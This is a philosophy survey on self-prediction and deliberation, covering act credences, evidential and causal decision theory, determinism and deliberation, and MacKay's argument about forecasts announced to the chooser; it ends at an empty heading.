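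Levi is right that when an agent settles the bet and the contract together, it need not worry that the two won't match. But he makes a large concession in his reply when he says that any betting rate an agent has for an option it is deliberating about does not reveal how probable the agent thinks that option is. In that case a betting rate of 1 doesn't show that the agent is certain of anything, and the inferior option need not disappear from the agent's options. Levi treats his argument as conditional, applying only to credences that fix betting rates. He allows that an agent could have other kinds of credence about its choice, but he considers them useless to a deliberator.

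Hájek thinks the argument fails even if we accept its premises about betting. An agent that is certain it will choose rationally may still not know which choice is rational, and until it works that out, both contracts remain serious possibilities. An agent that saw the best option immediately would have nothing to deliberate about, so a better slogan for its case would be that rationality crowds out deliberation. The agent in Levi's example is like this, because it already knows that A is worth 6 and B is worth 10. The purchasing agent at ten past eleven, by contrast, is still comparing the price with the penalty, so it has no settled preference from which to derive a betting rate of 1.

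Hájek adds that a rational agent need not be certain that it is rational, since whether it is rational is a matter of evidence like any other. He also questions Levi's use of "available". A diner who is certain that he will order red wine can still order white, so white wine is available to him in the ordinary sense. It is unavailable only in the sense that ordering it would contradict what he believes. Hieronymi's distinction between what is certain and what is impervious to a person's decision supports Hájek's point about availability.

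### Are act credences of any use?

Spohn also has an argument that doesn't depend on bets. An agent chooses the act it likes best, however probable that act is. The purchasing agent compares the price with the penalty, and its credence of 0.9 plays no part in this. Spohn sees no reason to attribute to an agent a credence that doesn't affect its choice.

Rabinowicz answers that even a useless credence need not disappear. The agent had good evidence for a credence of 0.9 before it began deliberating, and starting to deliberate gives it no evidence against it. A defender of the strong thesis should explain what harm the credence would do. (Some designs for programs that reason about their own source code do keep the program from foreseeing its acts, but for reasons unrelated to bets.) The credence may also be useful. If an option looks unattractive and the agent has hardly ever taken one like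 it, the agent can reasonably spend less time considering it.

Hájek thinks that credences are primarily for representing uncertainty, and deliberators are uncertain about what they will do. If you are weighing offers from two universities and one raises its salary by $10,000, it seems natural to think that you are now more likely to take that job, even though you haven't decided.

The strong thesis also rules out credences about things other than one's own choice. If Hájek is deliberating about a holiday in Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes, he cannot have a credence that she will worry, because that would give him a credence about his own choice. For the same reason, someone who believes her twin will choose as she does cannot have a credence about what the twin will choose. If the purchasing agent knew about the engineer's copy, it would have to give up any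 opinion about how likely the copy was to accept. Defenders can accept these consequences, but the consequences make the thesis much less modest than it sounded.

James Joyce goes further and gives act credences a central place in deciding. In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002), he follows Velleman in treating beliefs about one's own decisions as self-fulfilling. On his account, which Liu and Price quote, as the agent comes to see accepting as the better option, it becomes more confident that it will decide to accept, and once it is certain, it has decided. Believing something because one likes the prospect would ordinarily be wishful thinking, but here the growing belief helps to make itself true, so the agent always has evidence for it.

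But Joyce agrees with Spohn that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy, and that act credences must stay out of the calculation of which act is best. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* points out an exception. A man who enjoys defying predictions has a reason to avoid whatever he is likely to do. His case doesn't help Spohn, though, because the man has a use for a credence about his own choice.

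Joyce also holds that a deliberator who regards herself as free may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do, a view he calls the *evidential autonomy thesis*. He is therefore not defending the purchasing agent's figure of 0.9, which is a self-prediction based on its past record. The credences he has in mind change as the agent makes its decision.

### Liu and Price on transparency

Liu and Price argue that the dispute between Joyce and Levi is largely about words, because Joyce counts a partly formed intention as a kind of belief, and Ramsey and Levi don't. Both sides agree that a deliberator does not settle what to do by studying the evidence about herself. Liu and Price think this agreement is the important part and try to explain it.

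Liu and Price (2019) base their explanation in *Heart of DARCness* on Richard Moran's account of *transparency*. If somebody asks whether you believe that it is raining, you normally answer by looking at the weather, not at your own mind, so the question about your belief is "transparent" to the question about the rain. Moran holds that, similarly, a person answers a question about what they are going to do now by considering what to do. Liu and Price give the example of a bed and breakfast owner who asks a guest whether he will have toast this morning and whether he *expects* to order it. The guest answers both questions by deciding whether to have toast, although he could predict whether he will order it tomorrow by reviewing his habits.

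This also answers a puzzle that Hájek raises. A deliberator usually has more evidence about her choice than onlookers do, including slight inclinations that only she can feel, so it seems strange that they should have credences about it when she has none. Liu and Price reply that she can know her choice in a way that doesn't depend on evidence, and that she sets the evidence aside while she deliberates. They don't find the resulting gap in her credences alarming. A detective who was 75 percent confident at noon that the butler did it may have no definite credence while she thinks over new evidence.

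The detective's case shows that such gaps can be harmless, but it is not a close parallel, because she has learned something that bears on whether the butler did it, while the purchasing agent has learned nothing that bears on its record. Transparency is a better reason for the gap, but it seems to explain only why a deliberator would not *consult* her credence, not why she would lose it. Hájek points out that people have many credences they are not attending to. The woman considering adoption in Hieronymi's example trusts her friend's prediction while she deliberates.

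Liu and Price accept that some systems could have act credences while they deliberate. They imagine a man who carries a digital assistant that uses his past purchases and restaurant bookings to calculate what he will probably do. If we count the man and the assistant as one agent, that agent has act credences while it deliberates. Liu and Price would rather not count the assistant as part of the agent, because it bears no responsibility for his decision. A programmer could easily build such a forecaster into the purchasing agent. Whether the strong thesis would then be true of the purchasing agent depends on where we draw its boundaries, and Liu and Price say that this is partly a choice of terminology.

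### Vavova's marathon runner

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks Hájek refutes the strong thesis but overlooks the problem that makes it attractive. In a case she takes from Berislav Marušić, a woman is deciding whether to run a marathon. Training would take months, and she has kept only about 30 percent of her past exercise resolutions. She would go against her evidence if she believed she would see it through, but if she believes she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run.

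Vavova compares a runner who has a record of giving up training with one who is sure to train but has a 30 percent chance of getting a place in the race through a lottery. If they are equally likely to run, a bookmaker should give the same odds on both. But the women should not regard their chances in the same way, because the first can decide to keep training, while nobody can decide to win a lottery. If the first runner treated her record like a bad draw, she would be mistaken about what she controls and might bring about her own failure. She should still take the record into account, just as a smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can arrange for support and avoid trying to quit in a stressful month.

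Vavova concludes that deliberation *complicates* prediction. A deliberator may have credences about what she will do, but they don't have the same significance for her as for an onlooker. Vavova suggests two ways to make this precise. The woman might be more confident of success than the 30 percent figure would justify for anyone else, or she might accept the figure but hold it less firmly than she would the odds of a lottery. Vavova admits that the first breaks a standard rule that credences should match known chances, and she offers both only as sketches.

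Vavova's proposal suits resolutions better than it suits the contract. Whether the woman runs the marathon depends mostly on what she will decide on cold mornings months from now, and Levi does not object to credences about later decisions. The purchasing agent only has to accept or reject an offer by noon, and can easily do either. Vavova herself says that her claim matters to the extent that an action is hard to carry out.

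### What evidential and causal decision theory would lose

*Evidential decision theory* tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news, and *causal decision theory* tells it to choose the act that it expects to have the best effects. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the difference. Let u(A, S) be the value of doing act A when the world is in state S, where nothing the agent does affects which state it is. The theories then rank acts by these sums over all the states:

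Evidential: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Causal: U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem. You may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a good predictor predicted that you would take it alone, and otherwise it is empty. Suppose the probability of the million is 0.9 if you take one box and 0.1 if you take both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because that has an evidential value of $900,000, compared with $101,000 for taking both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the million is already there or not, and the two boxes together contain $1,000 more either way.

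Neither formula contains P(A), the probability of the act. But evidential decision theory uses P(S | A), which is usually defined as P(S and A) divided by P(A), and this ratio has no value if P(A) doesn't exist. Evidential decision theorists can avoid the problem by treating conditional probabilities as basic, which Hájek prefers anyway and Rabinowicz and Levi both accept. Richard Jeffrey's original version of the theory would still have to change, because he gave probabilities to all propositions, including those about the agent's own acts.

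Rabinowicz describes a further problem in general terms. Suppose you also believe that 90 percent of the people who find the million took one box, and that 10 percent of those who find the box empty did. Together with the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the million given one-boxing and two-boxing, these figures imply that your own probability of taking one box is exactly 0.5. Someone who accepts the strong thesis must therefore leave out some of this information, even though it might come from the predictor's records.

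Causal decision theory uses P(S), the unconditional probability of a state. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) quotes a passage in which David Lewis treats this as essential to the theory. When states correlate with acts, having a credence P(S) commits you to a credence P(A) about what you will do. In Newcomb's problem with a 90 percent accurate predictor, if p is your credence that you will take one box, your credence that the million is there is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). If you are 70 percent confident of the million, p must be 0.75, and if you have no credence that you will take one box, you have none in the million either.

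Joyce denies that causal decision theory requires agents to predict their own acts. Newcomb's problem supports him, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each state, so an agent can choose without knowing how probable the states are. Levi thinks the theory does require such predictions wherever it conflicts with its rivals, and infers that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. He would keep only theories that evaluate each option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option.

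The strong thesis also conflicts with an assumption used in game theory. Robert Aumann defended his concept of correlated equilibrium by assuming that all players begin with the same probabilities for every combination of moves, including their own. *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with indeterminate probabilities* (2013) cites Spohn's principle as a reason to reject that assumption. Rabinowicz thinks that much of game theory would be unaffected, because a player usually needs to believe only that the *other* players are rational, but he is unsure whether Aumann's results could be saved.

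### Credences that change during deliberation

In a well-known story, a man in Damascus learns that Death will meet him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has predicted his choice and will be waiting in that city. Suppose that survival is worth 10 to him and death is worth 0, that he trusts the prediction completely, and that his credence in staying is p. His credence that Death will be in Damascus is then p. By causal decision theory, staying is worth 10(1 − p) and fleeing is worth 10p. Neither act is better regardless of where Death is, so he cannot use the theory to choose without a value for p.

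Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, which Hájek summarizes, is designed for cases like this. The agent uses her initial credences about what she will do to calculate the expected utility of each option. She raises her credence in any option that does better than her current mixture of inclinations, then recalculates, and continues until nothing changes. If the man in Damascus starts with a credence of 0.8 that he will stay, staying is worth 2 and fleeing is worth 8, so he leans toward fleeing. If his credence in staying then falls to 0.3, staying is worth 7 and fleeing is worth 3, so he leans back. He settles only at 0.5. Frank Arntzenius has developed a decision theory in which deliberation ends at such a point, even if the agent is still far from certain what she will do.

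Similar models have revived an old proposal for reconciling the two decision theories. Ellery Eells and Jeffrey argued that a person who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the opaque box from her choice, so taking both boxes would also be the better choice under evidential decision theory. Huttegger explains how Skyrms tested this idea with a model in which the million is at first much more probable given one box than given two, but this gap shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain what she will do. While the gap is large, taking one box has the higher evidential value, so her credence in taking both falls. As that credence approaches zero, the gap closes too, and once it is below 0.001 the extra $1,000 makes taking both boxes the better choice. She gets stuck at the credence where the two values are equal.

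According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), Huttegger's solution is to let the gap shrink as deliberation goes on, whatever the agent's current credences are, so that she can end up taking both boxes. *When to take one box, when to take two* instead assumes that nothing the chooser knows while deliberating should affect her probability, given her act, that the prediction is correct, so the gap would not shrink.

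These models are good evidence against Spohn's claim that act credences play no role in deliberation, at least where somebody has predicted the choice. They are weaker evidence against Liu and Price, who note that even Ramsey could allow an agent to form credences between the steps of a long deliberation, as long as she revises her intention at each step by evaluating her options. In the contract case, if the supplier's terms don't depend on a forecast of the agent's answer, the agent's credence about its choice doesn't affect the value of accepting or rejecting. The agent could start one of Skyrms's calculations from its credence of 0.9, but it would still end by rejecting the contract if the penalty outweighed the price.

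## Deliberating while believing in determinism

In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), Peter van Inwagen describes a man in a room with two doors. The man believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but he has no idea which is which. Van Inwagen thinks the man cannot deliberate about which door to leave by. Nelkin, quoted by Caruso, agrees but adds that the man can still deliberate about which door to *try*, or even which handle to jiggle.

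*Sceptical Deliberations* (Chevarie-Cossette, 2020) says that almost everyone in the debate shares this judgment, and gives a more ordinary example. Beau is deciding which of two films to see when he learns that one is no longer showing, but not which one. He can try to find out which film is still on, or imagine which he would pick if both were, but it would be irrational to go on deliberating about which to see as if he had learned nothing.

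Ginet and Levi held that deliberators need some kind of ignorance about what they will do. The man in the room has that ignorance, since everything he knows is consistent with his leaving by either door. Both options are therefore epistemically open to him, yet he still cannot deliberate. So accounts based on ignorance, such as Levi's and Kapitan's, need a further condition, though *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* calls them a promising way to explain why deliberators seem to be free.

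The room also raises a problem for anyone who believes in determinism. Such a person thinks that whenever she makes a choice, the past and the laws of nature leave only one option open, although she usually doesn't know which one. Her belief sounds very similar to the man's belief about the doors, so if he cannot deliberate, it seems that she never can.

### The charge of inconsistency

Van Inwagen thinks the man lacks a belief that every deliberator needs. His argument against deliberating determinists runs roughly as follows:

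1. Anyone who deliberates between two actions believes that she can do each of them.
2. If determinism is true, nobody can do anything except what she actually does.
3. Therefore a deliberator who believes in determinism, and sees what it implies, has inconsistent beliefs about what she can do.

The two-door case supports the first premise because the man does not believe that he can leave by each door, and believing it would contradict his belief about the lock. Cohen (2018), in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, discusses a similar case of Taylor's. A soldier knows that his superiors have posted an order about whether to carry arms today and that he has no choice but to obey it, but he hasn't read it. He cannot deliberate about whether to arm himself.

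Many philosophers reject the second premise because they think people can often do otherwise, in the sense that matters, even if determinism is true. Chevarie-Cossette points out that a determinist who accepts this view, even mistakenly, has no inconsistent beliefs. The argument applies instead to what he calls *leeway sceptics*, who think they never have a real alternative to what they do. Pereboom and Caruso argue that even determinists of this kind can deliberate without inconsistency.

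Kapitan, in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, shows that deliberating while believing in determinism is less obviously inconsistent than it looks. A determinist believes that earlier conditions have determined whatever she will do, but she need not believe of any particular option, such as taking the left path, that they have determined it. She can also lack the belief that something determines her choice without believing that nothing does. The contradiction arises only if she believes, of every option, that nothing past or present settles whether she will take it. Since she will take one of them, she would then be committed to an undetermined future act. Kapitan finds this view of the deliberator's beliefs in Taylor, Ginet and van Inwagen, and calls it the Standard Interpretation. He thinks deliberators have a more modest belief.

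### Kapitan's hiker

A hiker comes to a fork in the path and stops to decide which way to go. A companion asks whether the hiker can take either path, and he says yes, depending on which he chooses. The companion asks which he will take, and he says he hasn't made up his mind. When the companion asks whether anything will cause him to choose one path, he says he isn't aware of anything that will, and that as far as he can tell it is entirely up to him.

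Kapitan thinks that a path seems open to the hiker if and only if he makes two presumptions about it:

- *Efficacy:* he would take the path if and only if he chose to.
- *Contingency:* no set of his own beliefs implies that he will take the path, or that he will not.

The words "as far as I can tell" express the presumption of contingency. This presumption concerns only the hiker's own beliefs, so he can make it and still be a determinist.

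Kapitan's account requires both presumptions, efficacy and contingency. Nadia, in an ice cream shop, believes she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it. But chocolate gives her a rash and she dislikes the taste, and she believes these facts will cause her not to choose it. She presumes efficacy but not contingency, so chocolate does not seem open to her. The man between the two doors lacks the presumption of efficacy, because he does not think he would leave by whichever door he chose.

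Suppose Nadia has ruled out chocolate and is choosing among the 32 remaining flavors. An astrologer has convinced her that the stars have already determined that she won't choose a particular one of them, but she doesn't know which. On the Standard Interpretation, she cannot consistently deliberate and must go without ice cream. Kapitan finds this unreasonable. Nadia is hungry, has definite tastes and will get whatever flavor she orders, so she has good reason to think about what to order.

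This is a good counterexample to the claim that nobody can deliberate while believing that an unidentified option is closed. But the astrologer has closed only one flavor, whereas determinism closes 31. According to Chevarie-Cossette, the number matters because someone who knows that one of a hundred options is blocked can choose rationally, but someone who knows that all but one are blocked cannot. Kapitan holds that Nadia could deliberate even as a full determinist, though he admits that intuitions conflict and that experimental psychology may have to settle the question. Getting beyond intuitions requires explaining how a locked door differs from an option that determinism rules out.

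### Pereboom's two conditions

In *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014), Pereboom proposes two conditions on rational deliberation.

*Epistemic openness.* To deliberate rationally among several distinct actions, an agent must meet two requirements for each action A:

- She is not certain that she will do A, and not certain that she will not.
- Either her doing A is consistent with every proposition that is settled for her in the present context, or, if it conflicts with one, she does not believe that it does.

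*Deliberative efficacy.* To deliberate rationally about whether to do A or B, an agent must believe that if her deliberation led her to judge A best, then under normal conditions she would do A on the basis of that deliberation. She must believe the same about B.

A proposition is settled for someone when she believes it and disregards any doubt about it. The second openness requirement allows for people who overlook what their beliefs imply. Someone might deliberate about catching a train even if she has settled on a plan that makes catching it impossible, as long as she has not noticed the conflict.

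The man in the room passes the openness test but fails the efficacy test. To pass both, he would have to believe two conditional statements:

- If I judged it best to leave by the left door, I would leave by it.
- If I judged it best to leave by the right door, I would leave by it.

He believes that one of these is false, because one door will stay locked whatever he judges. He doesn't know which, but he cannot rationally believe both.

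Suppose a determinist is choosing between a blue shirt and a white one. She believes that the past and the laws have already ruled out one of them. She can still believe that she would wear whichever shirt she judged better, and this can be true under determinism. If she is in fact going to wear the blue shirt, the past rules out the white one by leading her to judge the blue one better. Nothing would stop her from acting on a judgment in favor of the white one. If she had made that judgment, something earlier would have been different, and she would be wearing white. The locked door, by contrast, blocks the man after he has made his judgment.

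The phrase "under normal conditions" allows for weakness of will. Cohen describes a millionaire deciding how much to give to charity who suspects she will give less than she judges she ought to. She can surely still deliberate, so the condition cannot require her to believe she will always act on her judgment.

Nelkin explains the two doors slightly differently. She holds that rational deliberators must believe they have several alternatives and that their deliberation is the "explanatory nexus" among them, meaning that it will explain why they do one thing rather than another. For example, thinking about a lunch menu might explain why a customer orders an appetizer rather than a salad. The man's deliberation could not explain why one door opened rather than the other, since the lock explains that. Nelkin adapts the idea of a nexus from Daniel Dennett, who imagined a robot called the Mark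 1 Deterministic Deliberator. In Dennett's view, the robot has a real opportunity when the outcome of its deliberation will decide what happens.

### Caruso's choice of clothes

Caruso also gives a much shorter argument, modeled on G. E. Moore's proof of the external world. One morning he deliberated rationally about what to wear, considering the weather, whom he might see and what looked best. He believed at the time that causes beyond his control determine everything he does. Therefore a person can deliberate rationally while believing in determinism. Caruso says he is more certain of the two premises than of any philosophical argument against them.

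An opponent might deny that Caruso really believes in determinism. Caruso replies that this assumes the point in dispute, and that someone who believes that he believes something generally does believe it. But an opponent can grant that Caruso believes in determinism and deliberates, and deny only that his deliberation is *rational*. Rationality here requires consistent beliefs, and people often fail to notice that their beliefs are inconsistent, so a sensible choice of shirt is weak evidence that Caruso's beliefs were consistent. His example does show that believing in determinism doesn't stop people from deliberating. Kapitan concludes more cautiously that anyone who accuses determinists who deliberate of inconsistency has the burden of proof. Pereboom's two conditions support Caruso's view more strongly, because they describe a set of beliefs that a determinist could hold without contradiction.

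### Levy and the obliging predictor

Levy (2006), in *Determinist deliberations*, argues that even if a deliberating determinist's beliefs are consistent, her defenders must also show that believing in determinism does not put great psychological strain on her. He thinks earlier examples failed to show this. The demand is reasonable, since a person might hold consistent beliefs that she finds almost impossible to keep in mind while she decides. But whether she is under strain is a psychological question, so an example can make the absence of strain plausible but cannot prove it.

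Levy's example adds a predictor to the room with two doors. Sally knows that one door is locked and the other unlocked, but not which. An alien scientist predicts human decisions with perfect accuracy, and Sally knows that the unlocked door is the one the scientist has predicted she will choose. Levy thinks that Sally can deliberate, because she knows that which door she goes through depends on the outcome of her deliberation. Like van Inwagen's man, she doesn't know which door is locked, but she has no reason to fear that she will choose it.

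Pećnjak and Anić (2026), in *A Note on Determinism and Deliberation*, object that Sally has no need to deliberate, because she can grab either handle without thinking and the door will open. That is true if all she wants is to get out. But if one door leads to the street and the other to a cliff path, she has good reason to think about which to take.

Pećnjak and Anić's main argument is more radical, concluding that nobody ever deliberates in a deterministic world. They define deliberation as an extended, active process that an agent controls through her own efforts. If determinism is true, they argue, initial conditions and laws control all of a person's thoughts, so she is only the place where the thoughts occur. But this conclusion depends on counting a process as active only if earlier causes do not determine it. On Pereboom's definition, weighing two options to work out what to do is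 deliberation whatever its causes. Pećnjak and Anić also allow that a determinist could deliberate in a world where determinism is false, so their argument does not support van Inwagen's claim that *believing* in determinism is the obstacle to deliberation.

Levy's example has a different weakness. Sally's choice doesn't unlock anything, since the predictor has already set the locks. As in Newcomb's problem, what she finds matches her choice only because somebody predicted that choice. A causal decision theorist might say that if she chose the locked door, she would find it locked, and that she is merely sure not to choose it. The example of the woman choosing a shirt avoids this difficulty, because her judgment causes her to put on one shirt rather than the other. The shirt example is therefore a better example of efficacy than Sally's, although Sally's is closer to van Inwagen's room.

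### Does efficacy explain the difference?

Widerker (2019), in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism*, calls Pereboom's defense the most sophisticated so far but concludes that it fails. He argues that Pereboom cannot explain the relevant difference between a situation in which deliberating would be irrational and one that Pereboom considers suitable for deliberation. Pereboom explains the case of the two doors by appealing to efficacy. An opponent could undermine this explanation by finding someone who meets both of Pereboom's conditions and still cannot rationally deliberate, and Cohen offers such a case.

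Betty can press a left button, which pays her $1,000, or a right button, which sends $1,000 to Oxfam. She believes that neuroscientists have tossed a coin and will briefly make her either more or less selfish while she decides. She will decide to press left if they make her more selfish and right if they make her less selfish. They will not change her judgment about which button she has most reason to press. She does not know how the coin landed, so both buttons are epistemically open to her. Cohen argues that she also meets the efficacy condition, because she believes that under *normal* conditions she would press whichever button she judged best. Yet it seems she cannot rationally deliberate about which to press.

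Cohen then changes the story in stages. Betty believes first that neuroscientists programmed her at the beginning of her life, then that her community's training determined how she reasons, and finally just that determinism is true. He sees no relevant difference between any stage and the next, and concludes that a determinist cannot rationally deliberate either.

Cohen supports his verdict about Betty with a principle. Suppose someone believes that another agent will do one of two things, one of which will cause a certain event and the other prevent it, and that she cannot influence which the agent does. According to Cohen, she cannot rationally deliberate about whether to permit the event. For example, Alex, who is watching a billiards match on television, cannot rationally deliberate about whether to let the next player pocket a particular ball.

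Caruso replies that Betty, unlike Alex, can deliberate. Nothing Alex does contributes to the shot, whereas the causes of Betty's action produce it through her own decision. Cohen considers making an exception for events that involve the person's own decisions, but calls it ad hoc. That charge seems unfair, since the purpose of deliberation is to make decisions.

Even so, Caruso's defense goes too far. In Cohen's story, if the scientists make Betty more selfish, she will press left even if she has judged that the money should go to Oxfam. If they make her less selfish, she will press right even if she has judged that she should keep it. Her judgment makes no difference to which button she presses, just as the man's makes no difference to which door opens. It would be better to agree with Cohen that Betty cannot deliberate and explain this by her lack of efficacy. The efficacy condition would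 then have to concern the circumstances she believes she is in, not only normal ones. It could still allow the millionaire to deliberate, because she thinks that her judgment *may* fail to guide her, while Betty is sure that hers won't affect the result. Nelkin's condition seems to fit Betty well, and Cohen notes that Nelkin shares his intuition about a similar case.

On this reply, Cohen's stages do differ in a relevant way. In ordinary determinism, people's judgments about what is best affect what they do. If Betty believes at the last stage that her judgment won't affect what she does, she believes something much stranger than determinism. Cohen expects his opponents to say the difference lies in other people's intentions, and he reasonably asks why those should matter. This reply doesn't rely on them, since a random disturbance in Betty's brain that determined which button she pressed,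 whatever she judged, would make her deliberation equally pointless. The reply also seems to be the best answer to Widerker. Deliberation is irrational when a person believes her verdict will not affect what she does, and determinism gives her no reason to believe that.

### Deciding on something you may be unable to do

Chevarie-Cossette bases his objection on the premise that a person cannot rationally decide to do what she believes she cannot do. It is odd to say "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot", because we make decisions in order to plan, and a plan to do the impossible is useless. Suppose that Skye, a leeway sceptic, is choosing between a run and a swim. She believes that she cannot do one of them, but does not know which. If she decides to run, she can predict that she will run, and infer that she can. But between the decision and the prediction, she has decided to do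 something that, for all she knows, she cannot do. The gap lasts longer if she promises to visit her mother in two weeks but suspects for days that she won't go.

The natural reply is that Skye's decision is fine as long as she would run if she decided to. Chevarie-Cossette answers that this amounts to defining "can" conditionally, and that leeway scepticism is false on that definition, because people often would have acted differently if they had decided to. He thinks it would be ad hoc for sceptics to use one sense of "can" for deliberation and another for freedom.

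But his own point about planning suggests a reason for using two senses. A planner needs to know whether her decisions will lead to action. If Beau decides on one of the films without knowing which is still showing, he may well be unable to see it. Skye's belief in determinism gives her no reason to expect that kind of failure. Her plan is shaky if she doubts that she will visit her mother, but the same doubts would make a believer in free will's plan just as shaky. Caruso gives an independent reason for distinguishing two kinds of control. He argues that a person needs only to be able to affect what happens through her decisions in order to deliberate, but she may need more to deserve blame or praise for an action, for example that causes beyond her control did not determine it.

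### Are the conditions too strong?

Chevarie-Cossette's more successful criticism of the efficacy condition is that it requires too much belief. James can deliberate about which of two streets to take to work without any belief about whether either is blocked. He simply assumes for practical purposes that both are clear. Chevarie-Cossette also quotes Karen Nielsen's example of a climber with a hand trapped under a boulder, who doubts that she has the courage to cut it off but would be foolish not to consider it. He therefore proposes a negative condition: a deliberator must not believe that, under normal circumstances, she would fail to do one of the things she is considering if she decided to do it. This still excludes the man in the room, who believes that one of his two possible decisions would fail.

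The openness condition faces a more serious challenge from people who deliberate although they know what they will do. It can allow for some of them, such as the plaintiff Gavin, if he has some doubt that he will accept and does not disregard it. But Hieronymi's examples include people who are certain what they will decide, and the condition implies that they cannot deliberate rationally. Chevarie-Cossette mentions a chess novice whose teacher has told him to castle. The novice knows that he will castle, but wants to see why it is a good move before he decides to.

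Kapitan saw part of the problem. In his example, Mr. Hawkins decides one morning to take his son bowling at three, and asks his secretary to remind him at 2:45. At 2:44, preoccupied with work, he starts deliberating whether to play golf at three instead. He accepts the reminder at once when it comes, which suggests that he never lost the intention to go bowling or the belief that he would. Kapitan therefore requires only that deliberators *presume* they have no belief yet about what they will do, even if they do have one. Hawkins meets this requirement, but the woman who says "Yes, I know I will" about adopting a child does not.

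We may not need an openness condition at all. Kapitan needs one for cases like the compulsive truth-teller, who believes that he would lie to his friend if he chose to, but that he is unable to choose to. Pereboom's efficacy condition starts a step earlier, with the judgment about what is best. The truth-teller does not believe that he would lie if he judged it best, so if the condition applies to his actual circumstances, it already excludes him. Nadia does not consider chocolate because she has already judged it a bad choice, and she could reconsider if she learned of a cure for the rash. The people excluded only by the openness condition are mainly those who are certain what they will do but believe that it depends on their verdict. Some are certain because they have already made up their minds, and they have nothing left to deliberate about. But practical settling is enough to explain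 that, and it does not apply to the novice who has yet to see the point of castling.

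## MacKay's argument about a forecast shown to the person it concerns

The chess novice who knows that he will castle and the woman whose friend tells her she will adopt a child both learn about their decisions from other people. If determinism is true, a scientist who could read a person's complete brain state should in principle be a more reliable source. The scientist might derive the person's coming decision from that state and show them the forecast. Donald MacKay (1922–1987), a British physicist turned neuroscientist, argued that the person would never have to accept such a forecast, and that people are therefore free even in a deterministic world.

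The idea came from a puzzle that MacKay presented in about 1952 to a group of London brain researchers that included Alan Turing. According to *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science* (Coghill, 2023), MacKay imagined being able to inspect any part of his own brain. He realized that other people could see some states of his visual system that he could not, because his seeing them would change them. The part of his brain that stored beliefs raised a deeper difficulty, because if he believed a complete description of it, his belief would change it. MacKay compared this to the howl of a loudspeaker when its own microphone picks up the sound.

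### The argument of 1960

MacKay developed the argument in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). According to Norman (2004), in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*, his target was a "stock argument" against free will: if physical processes in my brain determine my decisions, a fully informed observer could know what I will choose before I choose it, so my impression of freedom is an illusion due to ignorance. Many defenders of free will replied that quantum events make the brain unpredictable. MacKay rejected this reply because he thought physical randomness would take away responsibility for a choice. He granted determinism for the sake of argument and denied that the chooser is ignorant of anything.

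The example of a choice between porridge and prunes comes from MacKay, in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* Applied to a man choosing his breakfast, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A scientist reads the man's brain state, B, without disturbing him, and derives from B and the laws of nature that he will choose porridge.
2. In state B the man has not heard the forecast. Every change in what he believes involves a change in his brain, so if he came to believe the forecast, he would no longer be in B.
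3. A forecast derived from B therefore loses its basis when the scientist offers it to him.
4. She might correct for this by calculating the effect of the forecast and offering one that will be true if he believes it. He would then be right to believe it. But if he disbelieved it, his brain would be in a different state, for which she had not calculated the forecast, so he would not be mistaken to reject it.
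5. So there is no forecast that he would be correct to accept and mistaken to reject. Until he makes up his mind, his choice is "logically indeterminate" for him.

The second step requires more than the fact that reading affects the brain. In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) considers a description of the part of the brain that controls breathing. Reading it might excite the man and change his breathing, but the scientist could calculate this effect and write a description that would be accurate once he had read it. MacKay thinks she cannot do this for the part of the brain that takes in the description, because that part would already have to be in the state that the description was going to produce. Like Ann predicting her own decision about her house, the scientist would have to keep adjusting for the effect of her previous adjustment, without end. MacKay credited the basic point to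 Karl Popper, who had written about the limits of predicting machines.

MacKay summed up the fifth step by saying that no forecast has an unconditional claim to the chooser's assent. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, MacKay (1970) defines assent as unconditional when anyone who accepts the theory and data behind a claim is logically committed to accepting the claim itself. For example, anyone who accepts the premises of astronomy is committed to its dates for future eclipses. In a later exchange with the philosopher William Hasker, MacKay said that for a forecast's claim to be unconditional, the chooser would have to be correct if he believed the forecast and incorrect if he disbelieved it.

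MacKay also used this idea to separate voluntary from involuntary actions. Once a sneeze is far enough along, somebody can tell the person it is coming, and the person can do nothing to help or hinder it. But MacKay thought that telling a man he is about to choose porridge only gives him a fresh opportunity to make up his mind.

### Forecasts that stay true when announced

A forecast that has lost its basis can still be true. Whether the announced forecast is true depends on c(f), what the man does when told forecast f, and it is self-consistent when c(f) = f. With two options, he can respond in only four ways:

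| | Told "porridge" | Told "prunes" | Self-consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has porridge regardless | porridge | porridge | "porridge" |
| Has prunes regardless | prunes | prunes | "prunes" |
| Goes along with the forecast | porridge | prunes | both |
| Defies the forecast | prunes | porridge | neither |

The scientist can announce a true forecast in every row except the last. Hearing the forecast changes the man's brain state, but many different brain states lead to the same breakfast.

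MacKay's regress is endless only for some choosers. Suppose toast is also available, and the man would choose prunes if told "porridge", and toast if told "prunes" or "toast". The scientist considers announcing "porridge", corrects this to "prunes" and then to "toast", and can stop there because the man would choose toast if told "toast". Norman reports that Hasker proposed a similar method, in which the scientist keeps correcting her forecast until further corrections make no practical difference. Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, suggests that with a powerful enough algorithm she could solve for a forecast that accounts for its own effect on the man.

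### Goldman's book of life

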